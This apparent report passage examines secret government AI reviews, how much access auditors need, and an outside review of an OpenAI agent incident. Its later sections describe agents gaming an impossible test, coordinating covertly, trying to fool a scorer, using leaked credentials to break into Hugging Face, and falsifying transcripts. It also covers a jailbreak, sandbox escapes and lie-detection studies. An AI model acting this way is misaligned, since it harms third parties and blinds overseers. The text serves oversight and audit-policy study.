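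The aviation scheme also differs from the AI laws in who makes the report. A pilot sends her own report straight to NASA, without asking her airline. Under SB 53 and the Code, the company must report, so managers, executives and lawyers can soften or drop an engineer's observation before the official report goes out. In California, the engineer can also report to the state herself, through the public portal or, if her job is to manage such risks, by writing to the Attorney General with legal protection against retaliation.

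## Government reviews that are kept from the public

A developer can tell a government everything it knows about a model without the public learning any of it. California keeps developers' incident reports confidential, but the law that defines what belongs in them is public. The US federal government went further in 2026, when it set up a review of the most advanced models and showed the rules only to the companies taking part.

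A company that truthfully answers a confidential government review isn't hiding anything from the government. The officials who receive the information then have to answer for how they use it, but Congress, the courts and voters can't question them about information they don't know exists.

### Secret facts, secret findings and secret criteria

Suppose a government agency tests an AI agent before it goes on sale. The agency passes an agent if it escapes from its sandbox in at most 1 in 1,000 runs. This one escapes in 6 of 10,000 runs, so it passes.

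| What the agency keeps secret | In the example | What outsiders lose |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | The six escapes and how the agent managed them | Customers can't guard against those routes |
| Findings | The verdict that the agent passed | Customers can't tell it from an agent that failed |
| Criteria | The limit of 1 in 1,000 | Nobody can judge what a pass is worth, and other developers don't know what to aim for |

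Secret criteria do the most damage because they make published findings nearly useless. Readers who don't know the limit can't tell from a pass how often the agent might escape. Suppose the agency published only the verdict and the limit, one escape per 1,000 tasks. A hospital planning to give the agent 200 tasks a day could then work out that the agent might escape as often as once every five days, assuming it behaves as it did in the tests. The hospital may decide that this is too often, even if the agency did not. An attacker would learn nothing from the verdict and the limit about how to help the agent escape.

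### The pause in the Center's public reports

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, had become the federal government's main tester of AI models and shared information about their capabilities with the public. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a separate review. TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* (2026) reports that three agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), had 60 days to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models", and that developers could then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before release. The order rules out making the scheme a compulsory licence.

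A week later The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told the Center to pause its public reports while the government carried out the order. Gizmodo's account of the story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, names the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, as one of those officials. The Center was expected to keep testing models and working with other agencies. In the statement Gizmodo quotes, a White House spokeswoman did not address the pause but said that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

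If the Journal is right, the public lost access to the Center's facts and findings at the same time. The reported reason for the pause may have stopped applying in August, when officials finished the new framework, but it is unclear whether the Center has resumed publishing.

### An order without an explanation

On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check its customers' citizenship, so it switched both models off for everyone. It had 90 minutes to do so, according to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026). Even Anthropic couldn't read the government's finding against it. The company said the government's letter "did not provide specific details of its national security concern", in a statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's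 blog post *American Government Takes Down Claude Fable*.

The concern seems to have been a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that Amazon had found in Fable. *Anthropic's Mythos Recall and the White House's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) cites a Journal report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump has cut off access to the world's best AI model* gives the two sides' conflicting accounts of what followed. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the government had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw Fable, and that Amodei refused. Anthropic said the technique had exposed only a few minor, already known flaws that rival models could also find. Katie Moussouris, a specialist in software vulnerabilities who reviewed Amazon's paper, thought its techniques were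 mainly useful to defenders.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in calling the problem minor, and the government may have known of something worse. Without the government's evidence, outsiders can't tell how serious the problem was. They also can't test the suspicion, raised by Hindustan Times, that the administration used export controls as a convenient way to act against a company it disliked. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, found the shortage of known facts troubling in itself. Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer, two policy analysts quoted in R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of 'ad hoc' AI regulation*, warned that unexplained orders would make companies hold back new models.

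### The framework that only participants could read

Officials finished the review framework by the beginning of August. On August 4 the White House briefed OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and a few other companies on it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* cites three unnamed sources who said the administration did not plan to publish it. Semafor's sources said the same and added that officials planned to promote the framework at a public event.

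Outsiders know of the framework's contents through press reports and people familiar with the meeting. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, writes that the framework reportedly covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" abilities that pose a "national-security risk", but that her source said neither phrase was clearly defined. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, seem to be excluded. During the review, the government would reportedly hold a model in a high-security environment, log all access in detail and limit how the developer's own staff use it. That last rule would give the government some control over internal use, but no one outside the process can check whether it is in the final text.

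Neither the government nor a developer has to publish the results of a review or even say that one took place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, volunteered that the company had submitted its model Astra and called the process "productive". The public therefore knows that a review happened, but not whether Astra met any standard.

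In September more than two dozen organisations wrote to the White House asking it to release the framework. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) lists signatories that seldom agree on regulation, including the conservative-leaning Americans for Prosperity and the consumer group Public Citizen. The signatories argued that the government has a duty to share the parameters of its reviews, that secrecy could entrench the largest developers, and that Congress should be included. Earlier that month the nonprofit Protect Democracy had sued under the Freedom of Information Act for the framework and the legal authority behind it.

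On September 10, CBS News found no indication of when the White House might publish the framework. The White House does not appear to have published it since.

### Anthropic and the British institute

The UK's AI Security Institute also tests models that developers give it voluntarily, and it has published unwelcome results. By August 6 it had disclosed that two models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its cybersecurity tests in July. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The institute said it had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off key safeguards, and that the 19 actions came from a few connected behaviours. On October 23, 11 weeks later, Anthropic published its own account of what seems to be the same test.

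In September, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the British institute, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). This was a change of practice, since the institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before its launch in June. Semafor's brief report gives no reason, but describes fears in Britain that only Washington would get to review frontier models. The same day, Anthropic promised "wide-ranging access" to an organisation that had investigated OpenAI's incidents, though what a private evaluator may publish depends on its agreement with the developer. It is unclear whether the institute has since received the model.

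Anthropic broke no rule by declining the British tests, and a single refusal is weak evidence that it wanted to avoid scrutiny. The harm to the public depends on who else reviews its systems. If the remaining government reviewer publishes nothing, the public will have no government findings to read without the British tests.

### The case for keeping a review secret

The White House did not answer Semafor's question about its reasons for secrecy, but it could give some good ones. A government report on a model's safeguards could help attackers as much as a developer's report could. Publishing the test questions would also let developers train models on them, and those models could then pass without being any safer.

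Companies may speak more freely in private, as pilots do in their reports to NASA. Some judgements also require classified knowledge. For example, to decide whether a model makes attacks on a power grid easier, testers may need to compare its methods with ones the NSA knows about but has never revealed. Axios reports that under the June order, the process for measuring advanced cyber abilities will be classified, while Nolan writes that it may be classified.

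These are strong reasons to hide test questions, working attacks and raw logs, but much weaker reasons to hide which models the government reviewed, which agency was responsible or what legal authority it relied on.

### What secrecy makes impossible to check

When a government keeps its review of an AI model secret, the public can't tell whether experts tested the model for a month or watched a half-hour demonstration. If an approved model later causes harm, the public also can't tell whether the agency missed the danger, accepted it or never tested for it.

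Favouritism is also hard to detect. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* describes critics' fear that officials would refuse to clear models whose answers they considered "woke", or would use reviews to extract favours from companies. There is no evidence that the framework has been used in this way. But outsiders would need to know the rule and both results to show that an agency treated two companies unequally, and they currently know neither.

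Smaller developers face a more immediate problem, because they can't sensibly volunteer for a review whose terms they haven't seen. Some fear that customers will come to prefer government-approved closed models. Stan (2026) makes that case in the title of *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. Nolan also reports the opposite view, that companies left out of the framework have fewer obstacles to catching up. Either could prove true, depending on whether buyers care more about approval or speed. Small developers could plan for both outcomes if they could read the criteria.

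### How nuclear regulators publish without helping attackers

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has to inspect power plants' defences without telling terrorists how to get past them. At least once every three years, it has a mock attack force try to reach equipment whose loss could damage the reactor. Its regulations describe in general terms the kind of attack a plant must withstand, but it keeps the details of the attackers' numbers and weapons secret. The Commission discloses that an inspection took place and says in general terms whether inspectors found a problem, but not what the weak point was. Each year it also sends Congress a classified report and a public report on the results.

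This arrangement treats facts, findings and criteria separately. The AI equivalent could be a single public page for each review, giving the model and version, the agency, the dates, the risks tested, the verdict and, in broad terms, the required level of safety. Working attacks and classified comparisons would go into an annex for congressional committees.

Unlike a nuclear plant, which must accept inspection, an AI developer can decline a voluntary review, and it would have a reason to if failures were published. The government could reduce that problem by also publishing which eligible models it had not reviewed. If a developer said nothing about a review, customers would then know whether one had happened.

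Officials would still decide what counts as a security detail, and they might remove something merely because it embarrassed them. Someone else therefore needs to see the full text. A judge in a Freedom of Information case can read disputed documents in private, so Protect Democracy's lawsuit is one possible check.

### Amodei's proposal of November 30

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei outlines federal legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, limits on AI systems improving themselves, and control over the pace of the whole industry. For testing and auditing, government agencies or organisations they license would have to test frontier models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block a model's training, internal use or release if the risk to the public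 was unacceptable. Amodei wants these decisions to follow "a well-defined administrative process to avoid arbitrary, secretive judgement calls" (quoted in Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

He had made a similar proposal on June 10, two days before the government's order against his company. According to Turan's *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models* (2026), he compared AI models to aircraft and called for a power to block or reverse releases. Extending the power to training and internal use makes sense, because a check before release comes too late for a model that has already been running inside the company. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), the government could also step in when a model's abilities passed set limits without a matching improvement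 in safeguards.

An agency could follow every step of a well-defined, published procedure and still classify the threshold, the evidence and the verdict. A law meant to prevent secretive decisions would have to specify what the agency must publish and by when.

Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026), in the conservative magazine National Review, said that Amodei's ideas had met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) covered Sacks's criticism from August. The DMV comparison is less damning than Sacks intended. When California's DMV suspended Cruise's permits, it announced the decision and gave its reasons, so Cruise could dispute them in public. Amodei has also faced the related charge that regulation protects big companies. He replied that Anthropic tries to slow frontier developers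 while favouring smaller ones, often through exemptions based on revenue or training spending.

Mowshowitz supports mandatory tests but doubts that they would constrain anyone. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he notes that the major developers already test their models and use outside testers, and asks how the law would make the tests and audits enforceable. He also expects that a developer could satisfy the letter of a risk assessment while defeating its purpose. The power to block a model would partly address these doubts, but only if a model can fail the tests and officials are willing to act when one does. Publishing the verdicts would at least show whether any model had ever failed.

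Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto any regulation they pass. Democratic Representative Lori Trahan is already co-sponsoring a bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act, that would put oversight of frontier models under civilian leadership. She told Nolan's readers that the work belongs "where it can be seen and questioned".

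## How much access an auditor needs

Even published conclusions about a model can mislead if the tester saw only what the developer chose to show. An auditor looking for something the developer would rather hide has to work out where the evidence would be. A dangerous ability leaves traces in the model itself, but examining the model won't reveal that a report was late or that a log entry was deleted.

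### From the model's answers to the company's staff

Suppose a developer knows that its model can write working attacks on hospital software and hopes that an auditor will miss this. With black-box access, the auditor can only type in requests and read the answers. A single working attack would disprove a claim that the model can't write any, but even a thousand failed attempts wouldn't confirm it, because a model has far too many possible inputs to try them all, as Casper, Kolt and colleagues point out in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). If the developer also provides the model's chain of thought and a "helpful-only" version, the auditor can better tell whether the model was unable to write the attack or refused to.

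A language model writes by calculating a probability for every possible next word or word fragment and then picking one. Suppose a dangerous question has a one-word answer, which the model gives 1 time in 1,000. An auditor who sees only text would have to ask about 3,000 times for a 95% chance of seeing the answer at least once (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). If she can see the probabilities, she needs to ask only once. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of partial view grey-box access.

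Casper and colleagues imagine an auditor who wants to know whether a model panders to its users' politics. With black-box access, she can only compare the answers it gives to conservatives and liberals. With more access, she can also see the model's activations, which are the lists of numbers that each layer produces from its input and passes to the next. She can then train a small program to predict a user's politics from the activations. If the program fails, she has stronger evidence that the model doesn't pander than the answers alone could give her, because the activations don't reflect the user's politics.

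An auditor with white-box access, which includes the weights, can also retrain the model. Safety training often suppresses a dangerous ability without removing it, and Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which retraining on a few harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safeguards. Retraining could therefore bring out the hospital attacks even if the developer had trained the model not to produce them. The training data might show how the developer trained the model to withhold the attacks, or that the developer trained it on the auditor's test questions.

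None of this would reveal that three agents escaped in May or that an executive heard about it in June. For that, an auditor needs what Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box access, such as documents and internal test results. She also needs incident logs and staff interviews.

| What the auditor gets | Concealment she could expose | What she could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | A false claim that the model can't or won't do something | Rare failures and hidden abilities |
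| Output probabilities | An ability that shows up in very few answers | Abilities that training has suppressed |
| Activations | Some lies, and answers taken from a different question | Kinds of deception she hasn't learned to recognise |
| Weights and training data | Suppressed abilities, and training on the test questions | Other models that the developer hasn't mentioned |
| Logs, documents and staff | Omitted incidents, delays, mild labels and cancelled tests | Records that the company destroyed or never made |

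Most of the documented cases belong in the bottom row, although arguments about access tend to focus on the model's internals. Cruise left the dragging out of its crash report, Boeing's engineers didn't report a pilot's slow reaction, and OpenAI gave Congress a vague footnote. An auditor with full access to the software, including any model weights, would not have found any of this.

Auditors need to test a system as well as read documents about it. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) argue that an informative audit needs at least black-box access, because such access provides concrete evidence about the particular system. They add that the results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system would behave in practice. That is true only if the developer supplies the real system and the system behaves the same way when nobody is testing it.

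### What Volkswagen's cars did on the road

American regulators tested cars on rollers in a laboratory. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that recognised such a test. According to prosecutors, as reported by the trade magazine Automotive Fleet, the car then switched to a mode that met the emission limits. On the road it switched to another mode, in which it sometimes emitted more than 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 of these vehicles in the United States, according to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*.

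The regulators had real cars and measured them correctly. Repeating the same test on a thousand more would have produced a thousand more passes.

The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, and West Virginia University found the difference by measuring cars' exhaust on ordinary roads with portable instruments. They weren't looking for fraud. The council's John German expected American diesels to be fairly clean, because the standards were stricter than in Europe, and hoped the results would help to improve European cars. But emissions were up to 35 times the American limit.

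The road measurements showed that the cars exceeded the emissions limit but not why, since a faulty exhaust system could have produced similar readings. Further investigation uncovered the software. To establish who was responsible, investigators needed evidence from inside the company, including an account of a meeting where staff disagreed about the project. In 2017 Volkswagen pleaded guilty to charges that included concealing facts from regulators and destroying documents, the Justice Department announced. The European Union has required road measurements for the approval of new car types since 2016.

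### A different model or selected answers

An AI developer could cheat in similar ways. It could give the auditor a more cautious version of the model than customers get, or switch on an extra filter only for her account. Casper and colleagues warn that if the developer knew her questions in advance, it could train the model to answer them well without fixing the flaw they were meant to reveal.

A developer could also give the auditor only selected results from its own tests. Suppose an agent escapes from its sandbox in 10% of runs, and the developer tests it in 20 batches of 20 runs. Each batch has about a 12% chance of containing no escape (0.9²⁰), so the developer has a 93% chance of getting at least one such batch. It can then truthfully report 20 runs without an escape. To catch this, the auditor has to see the log of all 400 runs or repeat the test herself.

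A model that can tell a test from real use may also behave better when tested, even if its developer has done nothing dishonest. Volkswagen's engineers, by contrast, had to write the software that recognised an emissions test.

An auditor can check a released product by opening an ordinary customer account, without telling the developer, and comparing its answers with those of the version the developer supplied. Brundage and colleagues suggest developing statistical signatures of models to confirm that the deployed model matches the audited one. For a model that runs only inside the company, the closest substitute is the log of how staff use it, which the developer holds.

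### Three simulated audits

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) uses three simulated audits to measure how much internal access helps, compared with asking more questions or using more computing power. The auditor was a small neural network, called a probe, trained on labelled examples. The researchers varied how deep the probe's access to the audited model went, how much data it had and the probe's size, and ran each combination 64 times.

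For the fairness audit, Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers, programs that answer yes or no. The probe had between 4 and 100 queries to estimate how much each classifier's average predictions differed between two groups of people.

The manipulation audit, which used 1,500 small classifiers, is closer to Volkswagen's fraud. A dishonest developer answers the auditor's query with the classifier's response to a different query. Goyal and colleagues chose a substitute that resembled the original but received the opposite prediction with about the same confidence. The probe had to distinguish these responses from honest ones.

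The third audit tested the probe's ability to detect lies by four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters: Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen. A user asked whether a statement was true, and hidden instructions told the model either to be truthful or to deceive. An answer counted as a lie if the model had instructions to deceive and gave the wrong answer about a statement that it otherwise judged correctly. The probe had access to the question and the answer but not the instructions.

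The fairness results are average errors in the estimated gap, so 0.10 means ten percentage points. The other two audits use AUROC, the chance that the probe rates a random dishonest answer as more suspicious than a random honest one. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1.

| Audit | Deeper access | More data | Larger probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Error falls by 0.01 to 0.03 | Error falls by 0.04 to 0.10, if the probe is fairly large | Error falls by 0.02 to 0.10 |
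| Manipulated answers | Score rises from 0.50 to about 0.69 on average | Helps up to about 100 queries per classifier | Rarely helps beyond the smallest sizes |
| Lies | Score rises by 0.13 with one hidden layer, then by 0.01 or less per layer | Score rises by 0.17 without hidden layers, 0.06 with them | Score rises by at most 0.035 |

An auditor who sees enough outputs can measure the fairness gap, because it is a difference between average outputs. Detecting manipulation requires more access. A probe given only yes-or-no predictions did no better than chance, however many queries it had. Adding the classifier's raw score raised the result by 0.08, and adding the layer nearest the output raised it by another 0.06. The layer nearest the input added a further 0.05, probably because it retained traces of the query that the classifier had really processed.

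Detecting manipulation therefore depended on access, but even with full access the average score of about 0.69 is too low to prove manipulation from a single answer. An auditor could combine many weak signals if the developer falsified most of its answers, but would have few to combine if it falsified only the three that mattered.

Cheating was much easier to catch when Goyal and colleagues chose the substitute query without matching the confidence. The raw score alone was then enough to detect it almost perfectly. The access an auditor needs therefore depends partly on how carefully the developer cheats.

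The probe detected lies slightly better with one hidden layer and 100 transcripts than with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, scoring 0.92 on average compared with 0.90. With both the layer and the 3,000 transcripts, it scored 0.98. The need for access also varied between models. From the text alone, the probe scored 0.91 on Gemma but only 0.78 on Mistral, so a rule based on Gemma would give Mistral's auditor too little access.

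Even a detector with a score of 0.98 can produce many false alarms when lies are rare. It might catch 90% of lies while flagging 5% of honest answers. If 100 out of 10,000 answers were lies, it would flag 90 lies and 495 honest answers, and someone would have to sort through all 585.

The high scores also apply only to the kind of lie the probe was trained on. With full access and the most data, the average score was 0.99 on that kind but 0.67 on others. In one of the other kinds, the model is pressured into changing its usual answer because a question could be harmful, which resembles a model hiding a dangerous ability during a test. On these lies, with the most data, the probe did no better than guessing on two of the models, scoring 0.49 on Llama and 0.47 on Mistral. Deeper access sometimes made the result worse, perhaps because the probe had learned details specific to the lies in its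 training data.

Real auditors would face harder conditions in some respects, since nobody will give them a labelled set of a developer's past deceptions to learn from. The classifiers had only five inputs and three small hidden layers, making them far simpler than a frontier model. The language models were full-sized, but Goyal and colleagues tested them on only one task, with benchmark data. However, a better method might achieve higher scores with the same access.

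The simulated developer cheated by swapping the query, but it passed on the model's true activations for the substitute query. No experiment tested a developer that supplies a different model. That model's activations would match its answers, so even complete white-box access might not reveal that the model had been swapped.

### A search for a hidden objective

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues ran an "auditing game" in which teams searched a language model for a hidden objective. According to Goyal and colleagues, a team with the model's weights and training data found the objective, while the team that could only send queries did not. The result supports giving auditors deeper access, but the successful team had both weights and data, so it doesn't show which mattered more. One game with a few teams also can't fully separate the effect of access from the effect of skill.

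Later work suggests that the advantage of seeing inside a model can be small. Avi Parrack and colleagues found that lie detectors with access to a model's internals only weakly outperformed those without it. Existing detectors also systematically missed some kinds of lies in Liars' Bench, the dataset that Goyal and colleagues used for their lie audit, especially when the transcript alone didn't show that the model was lying. An auditor with internal access has a better chance of finding a hidden objective or ability, but a clean result from a lie detector doesn't prove that the model is honest.

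### What an audit allows an auditor to conclude

Access is of little use to auditors who don't have enough time to use it. Under the EU's Code of Practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got about a week, which is usually too short to design new tests or rerun failed ones. The researchers who reviewed the Hugging Face break-in had six days and could not query the main model involved.

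Evaluators may also have to take the developer's word for its own results. OpenAI assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal ones. Evaluators could check such a statement themselves if they had the full internal reports and transcripts.

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves. The costs are their own loose estimates.

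| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor sees | What she can conclude | What could still escape her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of one system and a few internal documents | She found no glaring problems in this system | Any intentional concealment |
| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some model internals, past incidents, decision records and staff in several departments | The company ran the sampled tests as described and followed its rules in those cases | Undisclosed training runs and long-running concealment |
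| 3, high | Years; several million dollars a year | All models, continuous monitoring and any relevant record or person | The company has no undisclosed major training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and surprise inspections as well | The company complies, even if it has every reason to cheat | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

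At level 1 the auditor mostly trusts the company's statements, so she would have passed Volkswagen's cars. At level 2 she repeats some of the company's internal tests and checks that the audited model is the deployed one. She could catch selectively reported results and some model substitutions, but she still assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving her. She can expect to detect most concealment only at level 3.

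Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Neither level would reliably expose a developer determined to hide something. In January 2026, they considered level 3 very difficult and level 4 infeasible, and guessed that heavy investment might make level 3 possible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027. Until audits reach those levels, a clean result is stronger evidence against carelessness than against deceit.

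A good audit of one model also reveals little about models the auditor doesn't know exist. Brundage and colleagues propose that, at the higher levels, auditors compare the computing power a company used with the work it reports. If a company's chips ran for a total of 100 million hours in a quarter and the company can explain only 80 million, the auditor can ask whether the other 20 million are the result of poor record-keeping or of a model the company hasn't mentioned.

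Labels for access can be confusing because researchers define them differently. Brundage and colleagues include the raw scores behind output probabilities in level 1's "black-box" access, while Charnock and colleagues classify the same scores as grey-box. An audit report should therefore list exactly what the auditor saw.

### Would deeper access leak secrets?

Developers object that auditors could leak what they see, and the risk is real. Charnock and colleagues cite research showing that output probabilities can be enough to work out parts of a model's internal design. An auditor with a helpful-only version of a model could use it to plan a cyberattack. An auditor who works for several developers could also accidentally carry ideas between companies.

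Some of these risks have technical solutions. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and let auditors run analyses through an interface that returns only the results. Casper and colleagues call this de facto white-box access, because the auditor can run almost any test but can't copy the model. They also describe a scheme in which auditors develop tests on a mock model and the developer then runs them on the real one. Such an interface is hard to design because some harmless-looking results, such as the products of weights and activations, may let an auditor reconstruct the weights.

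A secure enclave is protected hardware that can hide the developer's model from the auditor and the auditor's questions from the developer. The UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have tried this approach, but Brundage and colleagues note that the trials involved only small systems that were not in production use. Charnock and colleagues say the tools need to become more efficient before evaluators can rely on them at scale.

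Developers can already use physical and legal protections to guard the information they share with auditors. They can have auditors work on their premises, on monitored computers and with accounts that expire. The International Atomic Energy Agency sends more than 300 inspectors into nuclear facilities. Financial auditors work under confidentiality agreements and conflict-of-interest rules, and they can lose their professional standing if they misuse what they learn.

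Casper and colleagues argue that such rules could reduce the risk from auditors to about the level that employees already pose. They suggest that employees may even pose the greater risk, because developers regularly recruit from one another. This argument is persuasive for a small team on the company's premises, but less so for a large group of auditors working remotely. Casper and colleagues also doubt that developers could hold auditors to the rules as firmly as they hold employees without outside legal support.

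Protections against leaks can also help a developer conceal things. A developer that runs the interface could change what the auditor receives, much as the dishonest developer did in the manipulation experiment. It may also see the auditor's questions and prepare for them. Brundage and colleagues therefore want secure test environments that prevent the developer from watching or influencing the tests. On-site reading rooms have a similar weakness if the developer chooses which documents to put in them. An auditor can reduce this weakness by picking log entries at random.

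The objection that audits would expose confidential information is weakest for the records that would reveal most of the documented forms of concealment. A list of incidents, with dates and the names of those who knew about them, reveals little about how to build a rival model. The company can black out customer data and details of unfixed security holes.

Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors, like financial auditors, to draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without adequate justification. This is fairest when the records must exist. For example, a developer that runs agents around the clock cannot plausibly claim to have no logs.

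## Who controls an outside review and its publication

An auditor can work inside the company with access to its logs and model weights and still be unable to tell anyone what she found. Access determines how much she can learn, but her independence depends on whether the developer chooses her, sets her questions, pays her, can end her access and decides what she publishes.

Suppose an outside reviewer has every log from July and finds that agents escaped three times. If the developer's questions cover only July, her report will leave out an escape in June. If she hopes to come back in the autumn, she has a reason to describe the three escapes gently, and if the developer approves the text, its lawyers can delete them. OpenAI had no such control over the researchers who found the German wiki, but they could see only what its agents had left on public pages.

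### How agents broke into Hugging Face

The breach of July 2026 began with a test called ExploitGym, on which OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). In this test, an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and bring back a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The test's designers estimate that this is impossible for 30% to 40% of the target programs, so many agents could not pass honestly.

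Agents stuck on an impossible task looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI meant them to work in isolation, but they all fetched software packages from the same server, and on July 8 one of them started a message board there. Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate valid flags. They believed the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject any flag they hadn't obtained in the intended way, so they tried to learn how the scorer worked and how to fool it.

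On July 10 an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. The agents were trying to beat a transcript check that OpenAI had never set up, and they hoped to find records of other ExploitGym runs on Hugging Face, with clues about the scorer. The next day they uploaded malicious datasets, got their own code running on Hugging Face's servers and moved deeper into its systems.

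### Three researchers and seven questions

On July 29 OpenAI agreed to an outside review with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood started at OpenAI's offices that evening, with two days to do the work. OpenAI invited them back on August 5 and 6 and on August 15 and 16, so they had six days in all.

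The agreement limited the reviewers to seven questions. They could ask which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what the agents did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they tried to conceal their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the nature of the test contributed. OpenAI asked for the last question. The others resemble questions that METR had published the day before in a post on how to investigate such incidents. The review did not cover three other topics from that post: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour.

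The reviewers also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach or the company's own investigation. OpenAI set the review period at June 26 to July 13. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May and went on compromising OpenAI's own infrastructure after July 13, so both were out of scope.

The reviewers could not query the main model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the breach and that its own researchers could not use it either. If so, the reviewers had no less access to the model than the staff did, but they still could not test what would have made it behave better or worse.

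The reviewers also could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They had to request datasets, and OpenAI had put together the first one, about 285 transcripts, by searching for signs of intrusion. Such a search is more likely to find agents that attacked something. After the reviewers noted gaps in their drafts, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simpler search for agents that had used the main message board. The extra time also let the reviewers correct mistakes. They had taken "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing on the board, for a stage in one of the agents' projects, but learned on the third visit that it was the name of an agent that organised much of the work.

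OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report except the review's scope and main terms. It allowed 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' chains of thought, down from more than 100 in the private version, and removed some details of how it had trained and used the main model. It also commented on the draft, and the reviewers changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response. They state at the top of the report that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except in the places they mark.

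### What the reviewers found

About 1,200 agents used the message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of them joined the attack, and a few coordinators handed out hundreds of assignments. Some agents persuaded others whose own tasks were nearly over to run experiments that would give the group information but probably ruin their chance of passing. Agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway.

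In at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, an agent also tried to falsify the record by making it look as if it had run one command when it had run another. All the cases the reviewers found were small tests, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the automatic scorer, not people. The technique matters more to an overseer than the aim because human investigators read the same transcripts.

Reading all the transcripts would have taken one person more than 30 years of full-time work even if each held only a million tokens (about 750,000 words), and many were longer. The reviewers, Wijk and colleagues, therefore handed most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents wrote well over 1,000 pages, made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. The reviewers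 noticed no deliberate lies but weren't confident that they would have caught one.

### What the critics objected to

Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher quoted by Nolan, said that OpenAI's terms ruled out a genuinely independent investigation. He compared the review to a plane crash inquiry in which the wreckage is already gone and investigators have days to read thousands of pages of logs. He is right that time was short, although three people could not have read everything in any realistic number of days. The wreckage comparison goes too far, because OpenAI says it encrypted the main model, which does not destroy it, and the reviewers estimated that they had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

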